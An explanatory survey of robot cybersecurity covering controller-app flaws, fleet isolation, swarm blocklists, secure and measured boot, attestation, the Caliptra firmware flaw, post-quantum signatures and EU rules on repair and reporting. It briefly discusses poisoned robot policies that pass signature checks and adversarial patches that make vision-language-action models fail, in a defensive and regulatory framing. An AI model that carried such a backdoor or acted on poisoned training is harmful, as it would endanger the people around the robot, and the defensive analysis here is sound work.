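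A robot should show who is connected and let only one person control it at a time. Modern Robotics describes flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. One flaw let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. Another let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory said no solution had been reported.

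When the lab sells the robot, the buyer presses a reset button. The robot then erases its maps, recordings and Wi-Fi passwords and adds one to N, which cancels every permission the lab issued. It must also replace any key stored on the lab's phones, because a seller could keep a copy. Unitree's cloud, for example, sends the robot's key to the owner's app. The ownership check would refuse the seller's next request, but a saved copy of the key would still work.

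The lab also needs to withdraw access while keeping the robot, for example when a student leaves or loses a phone. The cloud stops renewing that phone's permission, and access ends within 15 minutes even if the robot is offline. Raising N is faster if the robot is online, but everyone else then needs a new permission too. If the robot is compromised, the cloud has to reject the robot's own credential, or an intruder could keep using it, as tokay0 used the certificate from his vacuum.

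### Separating the robots in a fleet

Even with good access control, an attacker may take over one robot through an unknown flaw. In a warehouse with 30 robots on one open Wi-Fi network, 435 pairs of robots can contact each other. If the network allows each robot to contact only the fleet's server, 30 connections remain, and a compromised robot can't directly attack the others through a flaw like CVE-2026-76639.

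Putting a robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network does not protect its Bluetooth connection. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who worked on SROS2, told IEEE Spectrum that owners of Unitree robots should isolate the Wi-Fi and also turn Bluetooth off. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which suggests that ordinary owners may find it hard to secure their robots.

The server also becomes a more attractive target, because every message now passes through it. Shark's cloud service lacked narrow permissions, so it carried commands between vacuums in different homes on different networks. A fleet server needs narrow permissions too.

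### Blocklists built from accusations

Some robots, such as a search team working beyond the range of any server, have to communicate directly with each other. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that such robots watch each other for false reports and share a blocklist. Before the mission, a central authority gives every robot an identity, which the robot uses to sign its messages. When a robot sees another misbehave, it sends out a signed accusation, which the other robots pass on.

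A compromised robot can also make accusations, so the robots can't simply block every robot that is accused. The method assumes that honest robots never accuse each other, so if robot i accuses robot j, at least one of them must be compromised.

Each robot then draws a graph with a line between the two robots in every accusation. It finds a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines that uses no robot twice, and blocks both robots in each chosen pair. Every pair contains at least one compromised robot, so F compromised robots can get at most F honest ones blocked. A compromised robot that falsely accuses 50 honest ones still appears in only one pair, and it is blocked along with the other robot in that pair.

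The paper gives an example with seven robots, in which robots 1 and 6 falsely report that they have seen a target. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses both. Robots 0 and 5 travel to the false locations, find nothing and make accusations of their own. The matching pairs robot 3 with 6 and robot 0 with 1, so the group ignores what these four report about the target. This blocks two honest robots, 0 and 3, even though no robot made a false accusation. Those two can still follow the target and pass on reports from robots 2, 4 and 5.

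The method blocks every compromised robot only if, for every group of compromised robots, the number of honest robots that have accused at least one member is at least the size of the group. For example, if two compromised robots are accused only by the same honest robot, the matching can pair that accuser with just one of them, and the other stays trusted.

Wardega and colleagues tested the blocklist in a simulator on three tasks.

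| Task | Honest robots | Compromised robots | False information sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a moving target | 200 | 100 | Wrong target locations |
| Synchronise clocks | 100 | 45 | Times 1,000 steps ahead |
| Work out their own positions | 120 | 50 | Positions wrong by up to 20 metres in each direction |

In all three, the honest robots eventually blocked every compromised one, and their errors returned to normal. This took about 400 time steps for the clocks. For the target, the paper gives about 200 in one place and about 400 in another. The robots' controllers ran 30 times a second, so if each step is one controller cycle, the false reports affected the robots for about 7 to 13 seconds. That may be acceptable for a search team but not for vehicles that rely on each other's positions to avoid crashing.

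In the first two tests, the team compared the blocklist with an older method called W-MSR, in which each robot discards the F highest and F lowest values it receives. The operator must choose F in advance, and each robot needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours. Tolerating 100 compromised robots means setting F to 100, which requires 201 neighbours per robot, and at that setting information about the target couldn't spread in the simulation. With F set to 15, some robots followed the target, but the compromised robots never lost their influence. The blocklist doesn't require the operator to choose F, and one unblocked honest robot that sees the target can inform the rest.

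This method may also block many honest robots. In the target test, 100 compromised robots could have caused up to 100 of the 200 honest ones to be blocked. The swarm could tolerate this because it needed only a few good observers, but a team in which every robot carries a different sensor might not.

The assumption that honest robots never accuse each other is also hard to meet outside a simulator. Under one rule in the target test, a robot makes an accusation if it reaches a reported location and doesn't see the target. A real robot might miss the target because a shelf is in the way. It would then accuse an honest robot, and both could be blocked without any attacker. Ten such mistakes between different pairs would remove 20 robots from a fleet of 30. Requiring two or three failed sightings before an accusation would reduce these errors, but would give a compromised robot more time before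 it was accused.

An older scheme described by The Robot Report is more forgiving of honest mistakes. Lead robots receive a fixed number of tokens and spend one for each message. If the followers find that a message contradicts what most of the leaders sent, the sender loses the token, and a leader with no tokens left can't send anything. The scheme fails if most of the leaders are compromised, whereas the blocklist doesn't depend on a majority vote.

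The blocklist also requires each robot to have an identity that no other robot can use. If a fleet shared one key, as in UniPwn, a compromised robot could sign false reports in any other robot's name, and the wrong robot would be blamed. Robots can also report only behavior they observe, so a compromised robot that does its job correctly while secretly recording the building would stay off the list.

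## Hardware roots of trust, secure boot and attestation

Signed identities and narrow permissions protect a robot only while its computer enforces them. An intruder with full control of that computer can switch off the monitors, rewrite the permissions files and skip the signature check on the policy. Restarting doesn't help if the intruder has changed the software on the disk. The robot therefore needs at least one check that its software can't alter. That check starts from a root of trust, the hardware or fixed code that a device's other security checks rely on.

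Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* sets out the functions that every chip in a cloud platform should have. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, and the design is meant for data-centre processors, graphics chips and storage drives. A robot can still depend on such chips. If the kitchen arm's policy runs on a faster computer that the owner rents from a data centre, the arm's movements depend on how that computer's chips started up. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a flaw in Caliptra.

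### Secure boot, stage by stage

Secure boot checks the signature of each piece of software before running it as a computer starts. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a small computer used in many robots, the processor first runs the BootROM, code built into the chip that nobody can change after manufacture. The BootROM reads a hash from the chip's fuses, which the robot's maker can burn once and never reset. It compares this with the hash of the public key that comes with the next program, the bootloader. If the two match, the BootROM uses the key to check the bootloader's signature, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid.

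The bootloader checks the firmware that follows, and the firmware checks the core of the operating system. The operating system can then check the robot's programs and policy. If any check fails, the computer stops or loads a recovery version.

The robot holds only the public key, so taking it apart doesn't give an attacker the means to sign software. Unitree's update packages lacked this protection. A signature check alone would still accept an old version with a known flaw, because the maker once signed it. The chip therefore also needs to store a minimum version number and reject any software below it. The maker raises this number after an important fix.

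Jetson modules ship with these fuses unburned, so secure boot stays off until someone sets it up. A lab that builds a robot from a development kit may never do this. A maker that burns the fuses becomes permanently responsible for signing new boot software, since nobody else can. If the maker goes out of business or loses its key, owners can't replace that software, even to repair it.

The fuses can also hold secret keys that ordinary programs can't read. The Jetson uses one of these keys to decrypt a small file of other keys, such as its disk encryption key. A robot could protect its ROS 2 and cloud credentials the same way.

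### When a stage has a flaw

A flaw in any stage can undo the checks after it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently and that it can bypass secure boot. EDK II's developers have a patch, but Anthropic warns that it could take months to reach machines in use. The Jetson's firmware is also built on EDK II, so robot makers should check whether it contains the faulty part.

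An update can repair a firmware flaw, but not a flaw in the BootROM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes one that affected phones will have for life. An attacker needs physical access and special equipment to exploit it, but the most effective remedy is to buy newer hardware. A humanoid can cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is a good reason to keep its BootROM short and have outsiders examine it before manufacture.

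### How measured boot records what started

Secure boot decides whether software may run, but leaves no evidence for anyone else to inspect. Measured boot adds a record. Before each component starts, the component before it computes its hash and adds it to the record with

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)).

Here cᵢ is the next component, rᵢ₋₁ is the old record, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function. The record resets to zero each time the computer starts. Protected hardware stores it, and software can extend it but can't set it to a chosen value.

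A toy hash shows how a change to one component affects later records. For each component, it multiplies the old record by 3, adds the component's fingerprint and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. In the right-hand columns, an intruder has changed one operating system file.

| Step | Original fingerprint | Original record | Fingerprint after the change | Record after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
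| 1. Bootloader | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2. Operating system | 45 | 4 | 88 | 47 |
| 3. Policy | 70 | 82 | 70 | 9 |

The policy is the same in both cases, but the final record changes from 82 to 9. With the toy hash, an intruder could easily find another policy fingerprint that brings the record back to 82, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash such as SHA-256. The changed operating system can't erase the evidence either, because the bootloader recorded the system's hash before starting it.

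### Attestation with a fresh challenge

Attestation is a signed report by which a device shows another party what software it started with. Suppose a warehouse server wants to check a robot before giving it a task. The server sends a random number n that it has never used before. The robot's protected hardware replies with the record r and the signature

Sign(k, r ‖ n),

where k is a secret key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature with the robot's public key, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and compares r with the values it expects. Without n, an intruder could save a good report before changing the software and send it again later. The server must also check which robot's key signed the report, or a compromised robot could pass the challenge to a healthy one and return its answer.

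A list of approved final records grows quickly because it needs an entry for every valid combination of components. A fleet with three bootloader versions, four operating system versions and five policies needs 60 entries. The robot can instead send the hash of every component along with the signed record. The server recomputes the record from those hashes, checks that it matches the signed one, then looks up each component's hash in a list of 12 approved hashes.

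### The flaw in Caliptra

Attestation is useful only if the record describes the software that is really running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a root of trust, that could let it run unverified firmware. With that flaw, the record could not be relied on to match the running software.

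The Caliptra project had published a warning in August 2026 about what appears to be the same flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), Caliptra checked new firmware in one area of memory and then loaded it from there, without confirming that this area was the protected one. An attacker could therefore choose unprotected memory and alter the firmware between the check and the loading. Caliptra would then run the altered firmware, but a server or robot that requested an attestation report would receive one with a valid signature and the hash of the original firmware.

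The attacker must already control the firmware of another controller on the same chip. This is partly why the project rated the flaw medium severity, at 5.6 out of 10 in NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) and 5.7 in OSV. That rating makes sense for the flaw alone, but a root of trust is supposed to keep working after other parts of the chip have failed.

According to Help Net Security, a patch existed by the time Anthropic published its account. It is less clear which version contains the patch, because OSV lists 2.1.1 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. The faulty code is also in Caliptra's ROM. The corrected public design protects chips made from it, but any chip already made with the old ROM keeps the flaw, and its maker would have to rely on protecting the other controller.

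Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group (2023) to assess Caliptra in August and September 2023, but the flaw affects version 2.1, which came later. An audit covers only the code that exists at the time, so a project like this needs a new review for each version that goes into silicon.

AI models may make those reviews cheaper. Claude found the flaw by agentic code review, in which the model reads source code, guesses the rules the code should obey, and tests whether it can break them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares this with three other methods and finds that the simplest ones worked best. In tests on 21 old bugs, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when it was also given the rule that each bug broke.

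Those bugs came from a database and from image and compression software, so the figures may not carry over to firmware, but they suggest that makers should write down the rules their startup code must obey. The rule that Caliptra broke is short: the firmware that runs must be the firmware that passed the check. Attackers can use the same models and can often guess such rules themselves.

### Extending the chain to the policy

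If a robot's chain of checks stops at the operating system, it leaves out the learned policy that decides how the robot moves. The robot's software should therefore check the signature on the policy's weights and add their hash to the record. At two bytes per parameter, SmolVLA's 450 million parameters take up 900 megabytes. A computer that can read and hash 500 megabytes a second would finish in 1.8 seconds. The robot does this once at startup, not at every control step.

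If the software hashes the weights on disk and then reads them again to load them, it repeats the mistake in Caliptra, because an intruder can swap the file between the two reads. It is safer to read the weights into memory that other programs can't change, hash that copy, and run the same copy.

The record should also include the small files that accompany the weights. One of these holds the numbers used to convert the model's outputs into joint positions. Someone who changed those numbers could double the size of every movement without altering the weights. Speed limits, camera settings and ROS 2 permissions need the same protection.

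An owner who fine-tunes a policy every week can't wait for the robot's maker to sign each version. The maker can instead sign the boot software, and the owner can sign the weights with a separate key. An attacker who steals the owner's key can replace the policy but can't remove a speed limit enforced by the software the maker signed.

### Keys that unlock only for approved software

The record can also control access to secrets. The chip combines a secret s, which software can't read, with the boot record r to make a key:

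K = H(s ‖ r).

The robot encrypts its maps, recordings and network passwords with a key that its security chip derives from a secret stored in the chip and a measurement of the software the robot started with. If a thief starts the robot with different software, the measurement changes, the chip produces a different key, and the files stay unreadable. The files also stay unreadable if the thief moves the disk to another computer, because that computer doesn't have the secret.

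A genuine update also changes the record r, which would lock the robot out of its own files. To prevent this, the approved old software has to re-encrypt the files' key for the new software's record before restarting. If the update then goes wrong, the owner may need a recovery key kept somewhere else. This method also doesn't protect the recordings if a thief steals the whole robot and starts it normally. The robot still runs the approved software, so the files unlock, and the thief only has to get past a login to reach the recordings.

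### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the ordinary operating system can't read or change. The Jetson's processor creates one with Arm's TrustZone, which splits work between a normal side and a secure side. An intruder who takes over the operating system controls the normal side but can only send requests to the secure side.

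The secure side is a good place for signing keys and small, fixed programs such as a speed check or a fallback controller. A large policy would make predictions slowly there, because the secure side has limited memory and normally can't use the graphics processor. Some data-centre graphics chips can run a whole model in protected memory, so a robot with a remote policy could request attestation from the server before sending it any images of the kitchen.

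A protected speed check works only if every command has to pass through it. The kitchen arm's motors connect by USB, and if the ordinary operating system runs that connection, an intruder can send commands straight to the motors. To prevent this, the secure side would have to control the connection. A cheaper solution may be a small separate controller between the computer and the motors, with its own signed firmware and a fixed speed limit. An intruder could still stop sending commands, so this controller also needs a safe response when none arrive.

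### Attacks that pass every check

Secure boot and attestation would also accept Bühler and Schutera's poisoned policy if its trainer signed it. Once someone discovers the poisoning, a fleet operator can request every robot's attestation record, find the robots that loaded the bad weights, and stop giving them tasks.

Measured boot also records only the software loaded at startup. If an attacker takes over a program that is already running, as the flaw in LeRobot's network link allowed, the record stays the same and the robot's reports still show no problem. Restarting the robot every night would remove an intruder who can't alter the signed software, but the intruder might get back in through the same flaw. Some experimental forms of attestation also record the path a program takes as it runs, but this adds work to every operation.

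Approved software can also act on false information, and a signature on the software can't reveal this. Feng and colleagues note that false signals can hide obstacles from a LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, or give a robot the wrong GPS position. Software that works correctly will then steer the robot based on that wrong position.

The chip itself may be malicious, because chip designers buy blocks of circuitry from other companies and one of these could contain a hidden circuit. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a test at the University of Florida, where researchers hid such a circuit in a small encryption component. The circuit leaked the secret key through a status light when it received a particular sequence of three bytes. The chance of triggering it by accident is about six in a hundred million per cycle, so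 a test with a million random cycles would trigger it only about 6 per cent of the time.

The researchers' assistant, VeriChat, found the circuit by counting memory elements and identifying several that the component didn't need. It then confirmed the leak with a simulation and a formal proof. The researchers had hidden the circuit themselves, so the test is weak evidence that VeriChat would find one designed by someone else. VeriChat also needs the design files, which the buyer of a finished Jetson doesn't have.

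Attackers with physical access to a robot can also probe a chip that hasn't been compromised. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that silicon lets near-infrared light through, so an attacker who opens the package can watch the circuits work or disturb them with a laser. AMD's new Versal TR chips have a second layer of silicon on the back that detects such attacks and stops the chip from starting. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says the chips aren't tamper-proof. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a product from the chip company Rambus that adds similar defences around an unchanged Caliptra core.

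Most robot makers have more urgent problems than physical attacks. Modern Robotics describes a database of 1,134 published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, only 8 of which required attackers to touch the hardware. The count covers only flaws that people looked for and published, and network flaws are easier to look for. Still, it suggests that a household robot needs a working secure boot before it needs a chip that resists laser attacks. Makers of military or warehouse robots that strangers might steal have more reason to pay for both.

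Anyone who steals the maker's signing key can sign malicious software that passes the signature checks on every robot the maker has sold. The maker should keep the key in a device that signs files without revealing it, and require two people to approve each signature. The maker also needs a way to replace a stolen key. A chip with fuses for several key hashes lets the maker cancel one key and move to the next, but a chip with only one hash will accept software signed with the stolen key for as long as it is in use.

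### Signature methods that can be replaced

A new key doesn't help if the signature method itself fails. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, printed in LaPresse's *Cybersicurezza, nota congiunta di OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and aren't affected.

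The companies haven't named the algorithms, so a robot maker can't tell whether its own boot signatures use any of them. According to the fuller text in Dnews' *OpenAI και Anthropic προειδοποιούν*, both companies had planned to switch their systems to the new standards several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finished earlier. The change of schedule suggests that they take the problem seriously.

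Robots can't switch as easily as data centres. A humanoid sold in 2027 might still be working in 2039, and its BootROM will accept only the signature methods built in at the factory. An update can add a new method to the later boot stages. But if someone learns to forge the signature that the BootROM checks, they can replace the bootloader, and no later stage can be trusted. Scott Best and Paul Karazuba of Rambus argue more generally in Design & Reuse's *A Theoretical Attack with a Practical Lesson for Chip Security* that chips are lasting longer while the assumptions behind their security may stop holding sooner. Rambus sells security hardware and benefits from this argument, but the joint statement supports it.

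Moving to one new signature method would create another single point of failure. ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards, relies on the mathematics of structured lattices. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured-lattice problems. In a statement reproduced in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, the company calls ML-DSA one of the strongest methods available and finds no practical threat to it. But the result lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, and it recommends hybrid setups and systems that can switch methods quickly.

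In a hybrid setup, the maker signs each file with two unrelated methods, and the robot runs it only if

signature 1 is valid **and** signature 2 is valid.

An attacker has to break both signature schemes if the robot requires both signatures to be valid, but only the weaker one if it accepts either. SLH-DSA, another new standard, is a sensible partner for ML-DSA because its security depends only on hash functions. AMD's Versal TR chips have hardware for both. At common settings, the two signatures total about 11 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical older signature. That is negligible next to 900 megabytes of model weights, but it matters for a BootROM with very little memory.

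For robots already in use, the maker can send an update that adds a new signature method to the later boot stages, and sign it with the old method. This works only until attackers can forge the old signature. After that, the robot can't distinguish the maker's update from an attacker's, and someone may have to install the new software on each robot by hand.

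## European law and the repair of robot vulnerabilities

Robot owners depend on manufacturers to write security updates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including robots. Its preamble lists the "insufficient and inconsistent provision of security updates" among the problems it is meant to solve. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to build machines that stay safe even when someone attacks their controls. Both laws apply to anyone who sells in the EU, including humanoid robot manufacturers based in China.

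### When the duties begin

The Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report attacks on their products since 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Its other duties for makers, including the duty to repair flaws, start on 11 December 2027. In the 15 months between, makers must report attacks to the authorities, but the Act doesn't oblige them to fix the flaws that were exploited.

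Reporting duties also cover products sold before the Act applies in full, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The repair duties don't cover those products unless the maker substantially modifies them later. Coverage depends on when each unit goes on sale, not when the model came out, so two identical robots sold a month apart could have different rights to repairs. EU rules on radio equipment have required some protection for internet-connected wireless devices since August 2025, but they don't require makers to keep issuing updates for years.

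The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date lawmakers corrected from 14 January. HeadTopics' December 2026 news report, *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*, still gives 20 January.

### A maker learns of an attack

Suppose a company in Ireland sells a finished version of the kitchen arm to restaurants, with SmolVLA installed and a phone app for remote control. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, the company learns that an intruder has used a flaw in the app to move the robot arm at one restaurant. Article 14 of the Act sets three deadlines.

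| Report | Deadline | In this example | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Tuesday 8 December, 9 a.m. | The flaw, and the EU countries where the arm is on sale |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Thursday 10 December, 9 a.m. | How the attack works, and what the company and its customers can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | 4 January, if the fix is ready on 21 December | The flaw's severity and impact, and details of the fix |

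The company submits each report through a single EU platform, which notifies both ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). A maker with no main office in the EU reports to the CSIRT in the country of its authorised representative or, if it has none, its importer. The company must also warn the affected restaurants, and where appropriate all its customers, and tell them how to protect themselves.

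The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start them running, just as an engineer's discovery can. The company therefore needs someone who can recognise that a complaint such as "the arm moved by itself" may describe an attack. If that complaint sits in a support inbox over a weekend, the company could miss the 24-hour deadline.

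If an intruder breaks into the company's update server and replaces the policy, the break-in would probably count as a severe incident, because it threatens the integrity of the arm's functions. The first two deadlines stay the same, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, as Sorena's *reporting obligations* explains.

Many serious flaws never trigger a report. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a flaw counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it on a system without the owner's permission. Laflamme attacked G1 robots for research, and tokay0 attacked his own vacuums. On those facts, neither demonstration would have required a report, even though tokay0's suggested that hundreds of thousands of vacuums were exposed.

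The reports also create a risk, because the platform will hold details of flaws that attackers are using and nobody has fixed. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the platform an extraordinary target. Under rules the European Commission adopted in December 2025, the authority that receives a report can delay passing it on to other countries. A delay keeps the details among fewer people but gives the other countries less time to warn robot owners.

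### Repairs and support

For arms sold from 11 December 2027, the company must also repair flaws "without delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days. The deadline for the final report does little to speed up repairs, because the report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. A company that spends six months on a repair would meet the reporting deadlines, but it might have to justify the six months to a regulator.

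Security updates must normally be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that add features. The separation matters for a robot that runs a learned policy, because a new policy may change how the robot moves. A restaurant shouldn't have to accept new movements to get a security fix for the robot's phone app.

Support must last at least five years, or for the robot's expected life if that is shorter. It should last longer if customers can reasonably expect to use the robot for more than five years. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, so someone who buys a used robot arm can still install old fixes.

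Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under European Commission guidance published in July 2026, companies must still report attacks after support ends but no longer have to handle vulnerabilities. If the restaurant arm has eight years of support and someone attacks it in the ninth, the company must tell the authorities and its customers but does not have to repair it. The customers could then disconnect or replace the arm.

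The maximum fine for breaking the main security, repair or reporting duties is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

### Listing the software inside a robot

The company must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in its product. For the restaurant arm, the list might include the operating system, LeRobot and the app's networking library. If someone publishes a flaw like the one in LeRobot's network link, the company can search its lists and quickly find every product that may contain it.

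The minimum list covers only top-level components. If LeRobot depends on a second package that depends on a third, a flaw in the third could affect the arm even though that package isn't on the list. A careful maker would record every level, which software tools can largely do automatically. The maker doesn't have to publish the list, but market regulators can demand it.

Much of this software is free, and the Act places few duties on its developers. It doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source products they aren't responsible for, and it covers a free component only if the component's original maker earns money from it. The company that sells the arm must therefore do its own checks on components such as LeRobot. If it finds a flaw, it must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written.

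The maker's own cloud service counts as part of the product if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions. The Act would cover a remote-control service like Shark's, and a server on which the maker ran the arm's policy. A general cloud service that the owner chose and rented would normally fall outside the Act, even if it ran the same policy.

### Keeping a robot safe during an attack

Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation, as far as the circumstances and risks require. An intruder who stops the restaurant arm from working may cause a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act, while the Machinery Regulation covers attacks that could make the arm injure the cook.

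Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create danger. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them from corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in it, whether legitimate or not. Records of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must be available for five years after each upload.

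The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and nothing it learns may alter its safety limits in a way that creates danger. If the restaurant arm learned from each day's work, it would be allowed to learn a faster way to pack boxes but not to raise its own speed limit.

A fixed speed limit in a separate motor controller suits these rules well, because the maker can test it without predicting every output of SmolVLA. A slow movement can still trap a hand, so the arm may also need force limits and a restricted working area.

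A lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation either, so a walking robot would need a fallback controller.

The regulation generally excludes household appliances for domestic use, such as robot vacuums, because other EU product-safety laws cover them. Machines on the EU market before 20 January 2027 remain under the older Machinery Directive, which has no comparable rule about malicious attacks.

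### Model weights and training data

Neither law requires makers to use a particular product or algorithm. The table shows defences that would help a maker meet the main duties, and how far each duty covers a robot's learned parts.

| Duty | Suitable defences | Reach into weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent unauthorised access (Cyber Resilience Act) | Ownership checks, narrow cloud permissions, SROS2 | Stops strangers from replacing weights on the robot |
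| Protect stored data, programs and commands from unauthorised changes (Cyber Resilience Act) | Signatures, secure boot, encrypted messages | Covers weights on the robot, but not the quality of the data behind them |
| List components (Cyber Resilience Act) | Software bill of materials | Doesn't clearly require models or datasets |
| Withstand attacks that create danger (Machinery Regulation) | Fixed speed and force limits, fallback controller | Limits harm from bad weights whatever their origin |
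| Record changes to safety software (Machinery Regulation) | Protected logs, measured boot | Covers weights if safety depends on them |

The Cyber Resilience Act protects stored data as well as software. It defines software as computer code, and a file of model weights contains numbers rather than code, but a maker that left SmolVLA's weights open to tampering could hardly defend itself by arguing that they aren't software.

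Poisoned training data is harder to fit into the Act, because a poisoned policy that the Irish company had trained and signed itself would pass any check for unauthorised changes. The Act requires the maker to assess security risks during design and development, and a good assessment would include the source of its training data, but the Act does not specifically require the maker to trace or inspect demonstrations. To find every arm trained on a bad demonstration, the company would have to add provenance records to its component list voluntarily.

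A robot policy that fails when a printed adversarial patch is in view seems to have a vulnerability under the Act, which defines one as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. From December 2027, products must also go on sale without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the maker's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. A strict reading could keep most current VLAs off the market, since OpenVLA still failed about two times in three under Xu and colleagues' patch attack, even with the retrained encoder they tested. A more workable reading would let the maker control the risk by other means, such as a second camera or a speed limit. The Act's text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

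The EU's AI Act adds a more direct duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models and adversarial inputs. The Act as adopted set August 2027 as the start date for AI safety components in products such as machinery, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. A robot sold in 2027 may therefore not have to meet this duty. A control policy that only packs boxes, with separate software handling safety, may not count as high-risk.

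### A database of robot flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community's database, launched on 2 December 2026, suggests that many robots would struggle to meet the new requirements. According to Modern Robotics, 167 of its 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5 per cent) were open to network attacks that needed no login or user action. Only 49.8 per cent had a confirmed fix, which leaves 128 without one. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible, at least 40 flaws would be in both:

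167 + 128 − 255 = 40.

The community also judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

The data run to 16 November 2026 and include only publicly disclosed flaws, so they aren't a random sample of all flaws in robots. Researchers examine some brands far more than others, and a maker that publishes its own advisories can look worse than one that doesn't. A flaw marked "no confirmed fix" may already have been fixed, because a maker may repair a cloud service without announcing it.

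The security company VicOne, a subsidiary of Trend Micro, helped build the database and has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells robot security services that it markets as help with the Cyber Resilience Act. On the day the database appeared, it opened a stand at a robot fair in Osaka to demonstrate attacks on real robots. VicOne's *The Cybersecurity Leader Behind Trusted Physical AI* lists launching the Robotic Hacking Community among the company's achievements, and CTFtime's profile of the community, *robotichackingcommunity*, names researchers from a VicOne laboratory as the organisers of its hacking event. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* nevertheless calls the community "vendor-neutral".

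None of this makes the figures wrong. The database is open, so others can check whether a published flaw needs a login or has a patch. The estimate of physical danger deserves more caution because it depends more on judgement.

### One flaw with a patch and three without

In May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish maker of industrial arms that work beside people, disclosed a critical flaw in its PolyScope 5 software, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to the company's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), anyone who could reach a particular network service on the robot could run commands on its operating system without logging in. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, and customers who can't update immediately can turn the service off or limit it to trusted computers.

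The robot stays vulnerable until its owner does one of these things. Universal Robots noted that its arms aren't designed for direct access from the internet and that company firewalls usually prevent it. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, replied in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often have few internal barriers. An intruder who takes over one office computer may be able to reach a fleet of arms.

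Who installs an update can greatly affect how quickly a flaw is fixed. After a serious flaw appeared in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 sites that had not yet shown a fixed version. Where the hosting company installed updates, 96 per cent of sites had the fix within two days. Where each server's owner had to install them, 13 per cent had it within two days and 23 per cent within two weeks. Factories could be slower still, because they may have to stop production and test the robot again.

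The Cyber Resilience Act calls for automatic security updates by default where appropriate. Its preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The exception is sensible, since an arm that restarts while holding a car door could hurt someone, but it means repairing a flaw like CVE-2026-8153 would still depend on customers installing the update. A maker could reduce the delay by letting the robot download the update and install it at the next planned stop.

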